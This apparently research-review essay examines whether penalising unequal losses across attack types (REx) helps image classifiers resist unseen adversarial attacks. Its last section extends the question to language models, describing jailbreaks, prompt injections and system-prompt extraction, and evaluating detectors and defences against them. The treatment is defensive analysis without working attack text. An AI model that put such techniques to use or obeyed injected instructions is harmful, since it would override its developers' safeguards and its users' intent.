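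Eight attacks with different names may still have much in common. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM examples recognised other gradient-based attacks with an average accuracy of 99.80%. Most of the eight are variants of FGSM. This similarity could help a defence generalise within the family, but it also means that training on more attacks from the family adds little variety.

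The definition affects training as well as testing. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on clean images and 1.0 under PGD. Now count PGD as three domains by adding two tunings with the same loss:

| Objective | PGD as one domain | PGD as three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Group DRO | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Duplicating a domain can change a model's V-REx score even though the model and its weaknesses stay the same. Group DRO isn't affected, because duplicates don't change the largest loss. A defender who uses V-REx therefore needs a reason for how they count domains, and the fact that attacks were published under different names isn't a sufficient one.

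### Sorting examples by the weakness they exploit

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* suggests a quite different division, between examples that manipulate predictive features of the data and the model-specific "adversarial bugs" mentioned earlier. To tell which kind an example is, Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and average their outputs. They then compute

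$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the attacked one and $\tilde f$ the average output. *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between clean images from the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the other copies also respond as if the image had changed class, so the attack probably altered features that they all use. A score near 0 means that the example works mainly on the network it was made for.

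The table gives the percentage of successful examples with a score below 0.05, all from the same 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10.

| L-infinity limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4 | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3 | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.1 | 26.1 |
| 16/255 | – | 18.1 |
| 32/255 | – | 2.3 |

One attack thus produces both examples that manipulate data features and examples that exploit bugs in the model, in proportions that depend on the attack's size limit and on the model. If generalisation depends on the kind of weakness, labelling all PGD examples as one domain mixes two problems. The analogy with Colored MNIST fits only the examples that manipulate data features, since a bug may disappear after the next update and need not exist in another network.

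The two kinds also respond to different defences. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring examples from 32.3% to 8.0% at 3/255. But the average L2 change needed to manipulate data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. A defence can therefore remove many bugs without making the underlying features more robust.

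Any cut-off for this division is somewhat arbitrary because the scores lie on a continuum, and the method relies on separately trained copies of the network learning similar features. A defender also can't assign an example to a domain before making it, and would have to keep recalculating the scores as the network changed. The published shares come only from PGD. Bugs often need smaller alterations than feature changes do, so attacks that look for the smallest alteration, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, might find more of them. Attacks would then differ in how often they exploit bugs, which is a deeper difference than a recognisable pattern of pixels.

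### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful next experiment would repeat the aeroplane test across independently trained robust networks, training the discriminator on attacks against several of them and testing it on attacks against another. It would use all ten CIFAR-10 classes and leave out failed attacks. Ambati and colleagues' results make some success likely, but their networks were undefended. If accuracy fell to chance, the original result would mostly reflect the particular network under attack. The same test across checkpoints of one training run would measure whether the differences between attacks persist as the images change during training.

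Even if a detector can tell attacks apart, they may not be separate domains for REx. To test whether they are, one would measure the risks of many differently trained networks under each pair of attacks. If two attacks' risks rise and fall together in every network, as they nearly do for DeepFool and PGD at 8/255, comparing them gives REx little information. If training on one attack lowers its own risk but leaves the other's high, the two are distinct for the purposes of training. Recording which images each attack succeeds on would add per-image information missing from the average risks, and computing $JS_\Delta$ for each attack would show whether they differ in the weaknesses they exploit or only in the patterns they leave.

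## Does equal loss on known attacks protect against new ones?

Ibrahim and colleagues trained pairs of networks on much the same attacks, one with the REx penalty and one without, then tested both on attacks neither had trained on. The penalty raised ensemble accuracy on unseen attacks in all eight pairs. But the REx networks didn't clearly beat a network trained only on L-infinity PGD, unless the test included Carlini–Wagner or attacks that bend or recolour the picture.

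### Networks and attacks

The MNIST experiment used a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-18 and was run twice, first with a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step), then with weight decay and a learning-rate schedule chosen separately for each defence. The tuned results matter more because poor settings can hurt one defence more than another.

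Both training sets included unaltered images. The mixed set added L-infinity PGD, a weak L-infinity DeepFool and L2 Carlini–Wagner, while the PGD set added PGD in three norms. For each set, one network used pooled training and another added REx. Two more networks used multi steepest descent (MSD). One trained on MSD, and the other continued from MSD training with REx on the three PGD attacks. Other networks each trained on a single PGD attack.

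None of the networks were trained on AutoAttack or on the harder settings of PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. For each dataset, Ibrahim and colleagues left one of these attacks out of the ensembles because almost no network withstood it. They left out PGD with a limit of 0.4 on MNIST, where the best score was 5.1%, and the harder Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, where the best score was 5.3%.

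### Results on MNIST

The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly. The pooled networks trained on the mixed set.

| Test | L-infinity PGD | Pooled | Pooled + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.4 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| L-infinity AutoAttack, 0.3 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 58.8 | 1.5 | 31.2 |
| L-infinity DeepFool, 0.4 | 19.4 | 7.1 | 64.8 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
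| Carlini–Wagner, harder settings | 30.2 | 23.2 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 12.9 |
| All attacks together | 2.7 | 3.4 | 25.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| L-infinity PGD, 0.4 (left out of "all") | 5.1 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Adding the penalty to pooled training raised accuracy against all attacks together from 3.4% to 25.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by nine points. Accuracy against the seen attacks together rose only from 63.2% to 63.4%, so nearly all of the gain was on attacks not used in training, as the domain argument predicts.

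The size of the gain is misleading, though. DeepFool with a limit of 0.4 caused most of the pooled network's loss of accuracy, and REx raised accuracy against it from 7.1% to 64.8%. But PGD with the same limit fooled the REx network on 96% of the digits, so DeepFool missed adversarial examples within the limit for at least 60% of them. If the ensemble had included PGD at 0.4, the REx network could have scored at most 4.0% and the L-infinity network at most 2.7%. The improvement under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 0.3 is better evidence, but L-infinity training alone came within four points of the REx score there.

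The REx penalty also made networks more vulnerable to one attack they hadn't trained on, Carlini–Wagner. It lowered accuracy against the ordinary version of that attack from 59.9% to 41.4% after pooled training on three PGD attacks, and from 77.1% to 47.3% after MSD.

On MNIST, different attacks caused errors on only some of the same digits. The REx network in the table had 42.1% accuracy against the worst single attack in the ensemble, but 25.9%, about 16 points lower, when the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each digit.

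### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table comes from the tuned experiment. The pooled networks again used the mixed set.

| Test | L-infinity PGD | Pooled | Pooled + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| L-infinity PGD, 8/255 | 47.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.4 | 14.5 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| L-infinity PGD, 12/255 | 28.9 | 16.9 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 30.7 |
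| L-infinity AutoAttack, 8/255 | 44.8 | 33.5 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 44.8 |
| L2 AutoAttack, 0.5 | 57.7 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| Attacks unseen by every network | 28.9 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
| All attacks together | 16.9 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |

Against all attacks together, the pooled REx network scored 23.5%. A network trained on the same attacks without REx scored 14.2%, and the best network without REx scored 16.9%. The REx penalty lowered the score on unaltered images by 3.2 points.

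The ranking changes on the ensemble of attacks that no network trained on. MSD with REx scored 30.3%, L-infinity training 28.9% and pooled REx 27.9%. The ensemble is close to a test of one attack, because every network's score on it is within half a point of its score under PGD at 12/255. AutoAttack, a stronger search at the same limit, ranked the three in the same order, with scores of 26.8%, 25.9% and 24.2%.

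Pooled training reached only 34.4% accuracy against L-infinity PGD at 8/255, even though that attack was in its training set, while training on that attack alone gave 47.3%. A likely reason is that pooling gives half of the weight to unaltered images and the weak DeepFool attack. With REx, which shifts weight to the harder attacks, accuracy rose to 48.1%. Much of REx's benefit may therefore have come from correcting the equal weights, which a defender could also do by choosing the weights by hand.

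### The part played by Carlini–Wagner

Most of the pooled REx network's lead over L-infinity training comes from adding the Carlini–Wagner attack to the test. This lowers the L-infinity network's accuracy from 28.9% to 16.9%, while the REx network's falls from 27.9% to 23.5%. Only the REx network had trained on this attack. MSD with REx is a fairer comparison because, like the L-infinity network, it hadn't trained on Carlini–Wagner. It leads L-infinity training by 2.7 points when tested on all attacks.

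The Carlini–Wagner attack has no limit on how much it can change an image. Given enough time, it could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Accuracy against the ensemble therefore depends on when the search stops, so it isn't a measure of accuracy over a fixed set of alterations. With 30 steps instead of 20, and seven rounds of adjusting its penalty instead of five, the attack reduced the pooled REx network's accuracy from 29.6% to 5.3%.

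Ibrahim and colleagues report that REx still helps when they reject every Carlini–Wagner example with an L2 change above 0.5. They give no figures, so readers cannot tell how much of REx's advantage remains under a well-defined threat model.

There is some evidence that REx can help against the Carlini–Wagner attack without training on it. In the untuned CIFAR-10 experiment, adding REx to pooled training on three PGD attacks raised accuracy against Carlini–Wagner from 8.7% to 16.5%, while L-infinity training gave 11.2%. The opposite happened on MNIST, so the effect of REx on this attack seems to depend on the dataset or the network.

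The errors overlapped much more on CIFAR-10. The pooled REx network classified 29.6% of images correctly under Carlini–Wagner, the worst of its seen attacks, and 29.2% correctly under every seen attack, so almost every image it classified correctly under Carlini–Wagner was also classified correctly under the others. The errors overlapped less once the test included PGD at 12/255. Accuracy was 28.2% under that attack alone and 23.5% under the full ensemble.

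### Bending and recolouring

StAdv and RecolorAdv give the best evidence for the domain argument, because no network in the tuned experiment had trained on either.

| Test | L-infinity PGD | Pooled | Pooled + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 12.1 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 | 22.7 |
| RecolorAdv | 50.5 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |

The pooled REx network beat L-infinity training by almost 20 points on StAdv and 13 on RecolorAdv. Training on Carlini–Wagner alone can't explain these gains, because the plain pooled network also trained on it and did worst on both tests. The pooled REx network beat MSD by only about five and two points, respectively.

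Stable features are one possible explanation, and variation regularisation also produced its largest gains on StAdv. Gradient masking is another possibility, because both attacks search with gradients and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't report a gradient-free version of either.

Two side experiments make it less likely that REx had learned better features in general. In the first, the networks' features were frozen and only the last layer was retrained on a new dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, pooled REx reached 47.1% and MSD with REx 48.0%, against 49.2% for L-infinity training. REx improved on plain pooled training but did slightly worse than MSD alone. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

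The second test used natural corruptions such as fog and blur. Pooled training scored 26.5%, pooled REx 48.2% and L-infinity training 52.3%. This ranking deserves little weight because the scores look suspiciously low. Even an undefended network classified only 31.7% of images correctly when just their brightness was changed.

### One run of each network

Ibrahim and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for any of the robustness results. They restarted each attack ten times per image, which reduces the effect of chance on the attack but not on the training. They averaged three runs only for the SVHN and CIFAR-100 tests, and those runs repeated only the training of the last layer.

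An accuracy near 29% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.45 points from the choice of images alone, and retraining from a different random start would add more uncertainty. The scores of 27.9%, 28.9% and 30.3% on the unseen attacks are therefore too close to rank. The 11-point gap between pooled training with and without REx is much harder to attribute to chance.

Before tuning, pooled REx beat L-infinity training on the unseen attacks, 24.0% to 20.1%. Tuning added 8.8 points to L-infinity training but only 3.9 to pooled REx, which put REx slightly behind. Ibrahim and colleagues read the untuned results as a sign that REx makes up for poor settings. That would help a defender who can't do much tuning, but it also means that a weak baseline can exaggerate what REx adds.

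Training times also differed in the untuned experiment, where the pooled network stopped at epoch 50 and the REx network at epoch 330. Both stopped near their best validation accuracy on seen attacks, so more training wouldn't necessarily have helped the pooled network. On MNIST both networks trained for the same number of epochs, and in the tuned CIFAR-10 experiment the REx network trained for 30 fewer, so extra training can't explain the gains in those two experiments.

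REx was easy to add to pooled training, but when it followed MSD, the result depended on when the penalty began and when the learning rate dropped. In early untuned runs, REx also failed to improve a network trained only on L-infinity PGD. This matters because L-infinity training was the strongest competing method and a defender would naturally want to start from it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), using its designers' code. The network scored 3.8% against all attacks and 10.0% against L-infinity PGD. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 30% for that norm with a ResNet-50, and Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the gap to their smaller network. A single run with settings meant for another network is weak evidence about PAT, but it does show how much these results can depend on the architecture. Nobody has published REx results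 for the large networks that now perform best.

### Pooled training is hard to beat elsewhere

Ibrahim and colleagues had reason to doubt that REx would help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared 14 methods on seven image datasets in DomainBed, the benchmark they built. They trained 58,000 networks, tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the study three times. When they chose all the methods' settings using images from the training domains, no method beat pooled training by more than one point on average.

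The table gives average accuracy across the seven datasets for three ways of choosing the settings.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Pooled training | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.2 | 60.6 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.7 | 68.2 |

V-REx's deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures, where it scored 33.6% and pooled training scored 40.9%. Both methods average about 71% across the other six datasets. The Colored MNIST results fit the theory better when the test domain is available for tuning. V-REx then reached 67.0% and pooled training 57.8%, whereas both scored about 52% when tuned on the training domains.

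Later checks mostly agree about V-REx. *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024) reran it on two of the datasets, where it scored 86.4% against 86.2% for pooled training, and 78.5% against 78.8%. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) is more favourable to specialised methods. It separated test images by how well a pretrained model already matched them to their labels. On the badly matched images, specialised methods beat pooled training by up to 10%, though the strongest, CLIPood, scored only 57.1%.

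On the four attacks that no network had seen in the tuned CIFAR-10 experiment, pooled REx averages 43.8% accuracy and pooled training 36.2%. This 7.6-point lead is much larger than any in DomainBed, where no method beat pooled training by more than 1.8 points when averaged over the seven datasets. One reason may be that attacks differ more in difficulty than ordinary image domains do. The pooled network classified 80.0% of unaltered images correctly but only 14.5% of those altered by Carlini–Wagner, so the penalty has large differences to reduce.

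Another reason may be that the pooled baseline was too weak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful tuning of pooled training removed most of the advantages claimed in earlier papers. Ibrahim and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule but not the weight on each attack. A network trained only on the L-infinity attack averages 44.4% on the same four attacks, so it did as well as the REx network trained on three.

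### A benchmark of 706 networks

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well robustness to a familiar attack predicts robustness to unfamiliar ones. They tested 706 networks, most trained on one norm, against six unseen attacks each: a larger limit in the training norm, a different norm, StAdv, recolouring and two perceptual attacks.

Accuracy under the training attack predicted accuracy under other norm-bounded attacks well. A linear fit explained more than 70% of the variation between networks in every setting, and it fitted best when only the size limit changed. For CIFAR-10 networks trained in L-infinity, a linear fit explained almost none of the variation under StAdv or one of the perceptual attacks. Recolouring was an exception among the attacks without a norm limit, since ordinary robustness predicted accuracy under it well.

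Li and colleagues then extended the lines to predict how a network with perfect robustness to its training attack would perform against the six unseen attacks. The predicted average robustness was only 52% for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks and 35% for those trained against L2 attacks. These are long extrapolations, since no real network is close to 100% robustness to its training attack, and the straight lines fitted some of the attacks poorly.

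They also tested the MSD network with REx, which makes this a partly independent check. All three networks in the table are ResNet-18s.

| Training | No attack | Seen L-infinity attack | Unseen norm-bounded attacks | Other unseen attacks | All six, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 83.4 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| MSD + REx | 78.0 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 19.0 | 26.1 |
| Variation regularisation | 72.9 | 48.9 | 43.3 | 24.8 | 31.0 |

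Li and colleagues conclude that REx impaired robustness to unseen attacks. Their result seems to differ from the original mainly because their baseline was stronger. Their L-infinity network scored 49.4% under an attack about as strong as AutoAttack, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' scored 44.8% under AutoAttack. The MSD network with REx did about equally well in both studies.

This test is evidence against REx as a practical defence, but it is weaker evidence about the penalty itself because it includes no MSD network trained without REx for comparison. It also leaves out the pooled REx network, which had the large gains on StAdv and recolouring.

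Some methods that train on a single attack did much better. A larger network using hypersphere embedding, which rescales features to a fixed length, ranked 70th on the seen attack with 53.8% but averaged 46.2% on the unseen ones. The network that ranked first on the seen attack scored 70.7% on it and 35.8% on the unseen ones. Li and colleagues used standard attacks, so an attack designed for rescaled features might narrow the gap.

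### Other ways to use several attacks

REx isn't the only domain generalisation method that researchers have applied across attacks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, rehearse the arrival of an unknown attack during training. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take all but one of the attacks in a pool, compute the loss $L_A$ on them, and make a trial update of the parameters, θ′ = θ − α∇$L_A$(θ).
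2. Compute the loss $L_B$ of the trial network on the attack left out.
3. Update the original network to reduce the sum of the two losses.

For a small step α, the second loss is approximately

$$L_B(\theta') \approx L_B(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

The last term is large when the change that helps most with the known attacks also helps with the one left out. V-REx compares only the sizes of the losses, while this method favours changes that reduce the loss on both. This is closer to the goal of protecting against new attacks, but the left-out attack is still one of those used in training.

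Zhang and colleagues report better robustness to unknown attacks than earlier defences on several datasets, including ImageNet. Their method also trains the network to copy the features and outputs that a second, fixed network produces for the unaltered image. This resembles the stable-features approach, so the gains may not come from leaving attacks out. Rehearsal alone has had modest results on ordinary domains. In DomainBed, a method called MLDG that uses the same three parts scored 66.7%, against 66.6% for pooled training.

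Li and colleagues suggest treating groups of images, rather than attacks, as the domains. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust networks on images from several sources and found that robustness carried over to a new source. This is encouraging for a defender who has to deal with images from new hospitals or cameras, but it doesn't show whether robustness carries over to a new attack.

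### Does equalising the losses help on unseen attacks?

The first prediction was that a network with equal losses on its training attacks would do better on unseen attacks than a pooled network trained on the same attacks. The published results support it. Ensemble accuracy on the attacks each network hadn't seen rose in all eight pairs, by 3.1 to 22.5 points, and StAdv and RecolorAdv scores both rose in the two pairs tested on them. But there were two large drops under Carlini–Wagner on MNIST, the runs weren't repeated, and the gains on MNIST came partly from a weak search.

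To settle the question, someone should train each pair at least five times from different random starts, limit the size of every attack, and leave one whole family of attacks out of training at a time. The final test should use attacks designed against the trained networks. If the REx networks still do better on most of the left-out families, the prediction holds. If they also do better than networks from L-infinity training, REx would be useful in practice.

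### Are stronger settings easier than new families?

Results from ordinary adversarial training support the second prediction well. OODRobustBench found that robustness carries over more predictably to a larger limit than to another norm, and hardly at all to StAdv. The REx results fit it less well, since REx improved on pooled training by 11 points under PGD at 12/255 but by 28 under StAdv and 39 under RecolorAdv.

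These gains are hard to compare because some attacks are more difficult than others. A fairer measure would also include a network trained on the test attack itself. If pooled training scores 20%, REx 30% and that network 60%, REx has closed a quarter of the gap between the other two. Repeating this for larger perturbation limits and for new attack families would show which kind of change REx handles better. Until someone does this, the prediction remains unconfirmed for REx, though it is sound for adversarial training in general.

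### Do the domain labels matter?

The evidence doesn't settle the third prediction, that knowing which attack produced each image gives a benefit that pooling doesn't. REx beat pooled training on the same attacks, so the variety of attacks alone can't explain its gains. Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that more varied attacks in training can fail to help against new ones. In one experiment, a network trained on L2 attacks alone scored 7.67% against L-infinity attacks and 49.22% against recolouring. Training on both L2 and StAdv attacks gave 7.57% and 31.33%. Training on L2 attacks alone, with a penalty on the changes they caused in the logits, gave 25.22% and 54.70%.

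But REx may work simply because it gives hard attacks more weight. MSD, which picks the worst step for each image and never compares domains, scored 27.4% on the attacks that no network saw in training, half a percentage point below pooled REx. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried keeping MSD as the main training attack and adding the variance of the three PGD losses as a penalty. This doubled the computation, and they saw no benefit. If differences between attacks carried extra information about unseen ones, the penalty should have brought at least a small improvement.

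A comparison between four networks would decide the matter. All four would start from the same pooled network and train on the same attacks for the same number of steps:

- One uses V-REx.
- One uses group DRO, which Ibrahim and colleagues name as future work.
- One keeps a fixed weight on each attack, equal to the average weight that V-REx gave it.
- One uses V-REx with shuffled labels, so that each "domain" is a random mixture of all the attacks.

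If fixed weights do as well as V-REx, the comparison between attacks was only a way of finding good weights. If shuffled labels do as well, even the weights didn't matter, and the benefit came from something else in the procedure, such as resetting the optimiser. The domain argument holds only if V-REx beats both on families of attacks that none of the four networks has seen.

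## Does the idea carry over to attacks on language models?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested REx only on small image classifiers. Language models are a natural next case because their attackers have even more freedom, which makes it harder for a defender to list every possible attack.

### What changes when the input is text

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request that its safety training would normally lead it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The text is often in an email or web page that the model is reading.

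Threat models for images usually limit how much pixel values can change, but text has no agreed equivalent. An attacker can rewrite a whole prompt without changing its meaning, or reverse the meaning by adding the word "not". This is a problem for the worst-case view, which needs a defined set of allowed changes, and it makes the domain view more attractive.

Researchers usually group attacks on language models into families by technique, such as jailbreaks that people write by hand and jailbreaks that a search program finds. These families are less sharply defined than norms, and two papers may define them differently.

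Many of the defences are detectors, which label a prompt as malicious or benign. This changes the relation between domain and label. A CIFAR-10 picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" under every attack, so knowing the attack doesn't help predict the label. But every prompt in a collection of jailbreaks has the label "malicious", so a detector can predict the label from any quirk that identifies the collection.

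### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much detectors depend on such quirks. Its benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. It covers plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets such as passwords, and ordinary text such as office emails. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

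Fomin tested the probe in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one. Two datasets share a task, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds of this second test.

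The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. The probe put about 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four models, the drop in AUC from cross-validation to held-out datasets ranged from 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.165 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

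Part of this gap may arise because the score pools ratings from 17 separately trained probes, and the best cut-off between malicious and benign varies widely among them. Two probes can each rank prompts well and still produce a poor combined ranking if one gives higher ratings to everything. Fomin could hardly avoid pooling, because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign and so have no AUC of their own.

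However, a detector in use needs a cut-off chosen in advance, and accuracy at a fixed cut-off also fell. On one dataset of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On emails from the energy company Enron, all of them harmless, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. The probe thus flagged more than one in six of these emails, so unfamiliar harmless text can cause errors even without a new attack.

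A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using the same activations. Its accuracy was 96.6% with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a larger set of features meant to be easier to interpret. Both figures are far above the score in the image test with nine attacks. But prompt datasets differ in topic, length and layout as well as in attack technique, so they can be easy to tell apart even if their attacks work in the same way.

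Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to a few bad features. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the most weight in the Llama detector, 14 owed their usefulness to particular datasets. Removing these 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information.

### Seven remedies

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last in the table on Gemma-3-27B. Before any remedy, the Llama probe was 81.8% accurate on held-out datasets.

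| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train features from which a second network can't name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
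| Set 22 dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The first resembles Bashivan and colleagues' method for attacked images, and its effect varied a lot between datasets and training runs. The second, which removed the 16 directions that identify the dataset, did the most harm. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks.

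Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to matching feature distributions was weak for attacked images but is strong for these datasets. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless emails, features that have the same distribution in both can't separate attacks from harmless emails.

Fomin didn't try REx or group DRO, and there is reason to doubt that REx would have done better. The probe was more than 94% accurate on new prompts from five of the six training datasets that have an official test set. Its losses were probably low on most of the training datasets, so a penalty on unequal losses would have had little effect, as in the earlier example of digits with thick and thin borders.

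### Datasets and attack categories

The domains in this experiment are datasets, while Ibrahim and colleagues' are attacks. Fomin also ran a test closer to theirs, holding out one category of prompts at a time. The table compares accuracy in the two tests.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
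| Prompt injections inside other text | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign text | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Holding out categories lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points, much less than the 8.4 points lost between familiar datasets and new ones. For jailbreaks and injections, training on other datasets from the same category added at most one point of accuracy. On one set of email injections, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were left out as well. Training on the same category helped more for plain harmful requests, probably because the two datasets in that category produce similar activations.

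A dataset's category is therefore a poor guide to which training data will help with it. The probe caught 90.8% of one set of plain harmful requests but only 42.8% of the other, even though both belong to the same category and each was held out on its own. A defender who treats each attack family as one domain may be grouping the data wrongly.

These results count against the assumption that seen attacks represent unseen ones. Training on the other datasets didn't prepare the probe well for the one left out, even though nobody had chosen that one to defeat it. Fomin points out that the test doesn't measure robustness to adaptive attackers, who would probably do more damage. But some of the 8.4-point loss comes from unfamiliar harmless text and formatting, so that figure overstates how badly known attacks represent new ones.

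### Near-perfect transfer to new families

Two papers from late 2026 report almost no loss on new attack families. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that adjusts the language model instead of adding a detector. The defence keeps the model's weights fixed and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of 20% of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They trained it on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, then tested it on five models against nine kinds of attack.

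Defended models trained on harmful examples from three families (plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and an automated attack called GCG) rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. Models trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44%, even though their training data contained no jailbreaks. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave 98.32%, and training only on GCG gave 97.18%. Spreading the same total of 15 examples over three families therefore brought no visible benefit.

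Many of the nine kinds of attack are similar. Six of them, including GCG, use the model's gradients to search for text, and one of those six is an extension of GCG. Even without a defence, the models rejected 71.2% of the test prompts. The next table separates the groups and gives rejection rates averaged over the five models.

| Attack in the test | No defence | Defence trained on plain requests only |
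|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4 | 99.3 |
| Six gradient-based attacks | 74.1 | 96.7 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 |
| PAIR, an automated attack that needs no gradients | 48.9 | 93.8 |

The last two rows are good evidence of transfer. Neither kind of attack was in the training data, neither is a variant of GCG, and the undefended models often failed against both.

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, so that the attacks could respond to the defence. The models rejected 85.2% of prompts on average, compared with 94.7% for the same two attacks in the ordinary test, so failures nearly tripled. DeepSeek-7B rejected only about 72% of the prompts from each attack. The defence kept most of its advantage, since undefended models rejected 59.2%. But GCG and PAIR are existing attacks, and one designed specifically to beat this defence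 might succeed more often.

The second result concerns prompt leakage, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a detector that analyses a user's whole series of queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. A classifier then analyses the resulting network, using only the strength and arrangement of the links.

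They trained this classifier on three attack families and tested it on a fourth, for each of four families in turn. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms on benign examples. There are two reasons to doubt that the held-out domains were really new:

- The classifier sees only how similar the queries are to one another, and all four families generate many related queries. A held-out family may use new wording but still be familiar in the one respect that the classifier can detect.
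- The benign examples in the test came from the same pool as those in training. Fomin's results show that unfamiliar harmless text can cause many errors, and this test didn't include any. In other tests of the full system, on real multi-turn conversations, 1.3% to 3.4% of benign queries set off a false alarm.

Relying on a shared trait makes sense if attacks need that trait to succeed. But Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that direct attacks may succeed with a single query and that repeated attempts need not resemble one another. The classifier runs only once 30 queries are linked. Until then, AdvGuard relies on checking each query separately, a method that caught only 69% of attacks when used alone on the multi-turn conversations.

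Nayan and colleagues also placed AdvGuard between a model and two attacks that adjust their queries based on the model's replies. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. The attacks could react to a refusal, but they weren't adaptive in Athalye and colleagues' sense, because nobody had redesigned them to avoid the similarity that AdvGuard looks for.

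A detector may not need to train on attacked examples at all. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for models that accept both images and text, using ordinary safe inputs and plainly unsafe requests. Its average AUC on five unseen attacks was 0.9999. However, the safe and unsafe training prompts came from two different datasets, so the detector could have learned some of the quirks that worry Fomin.

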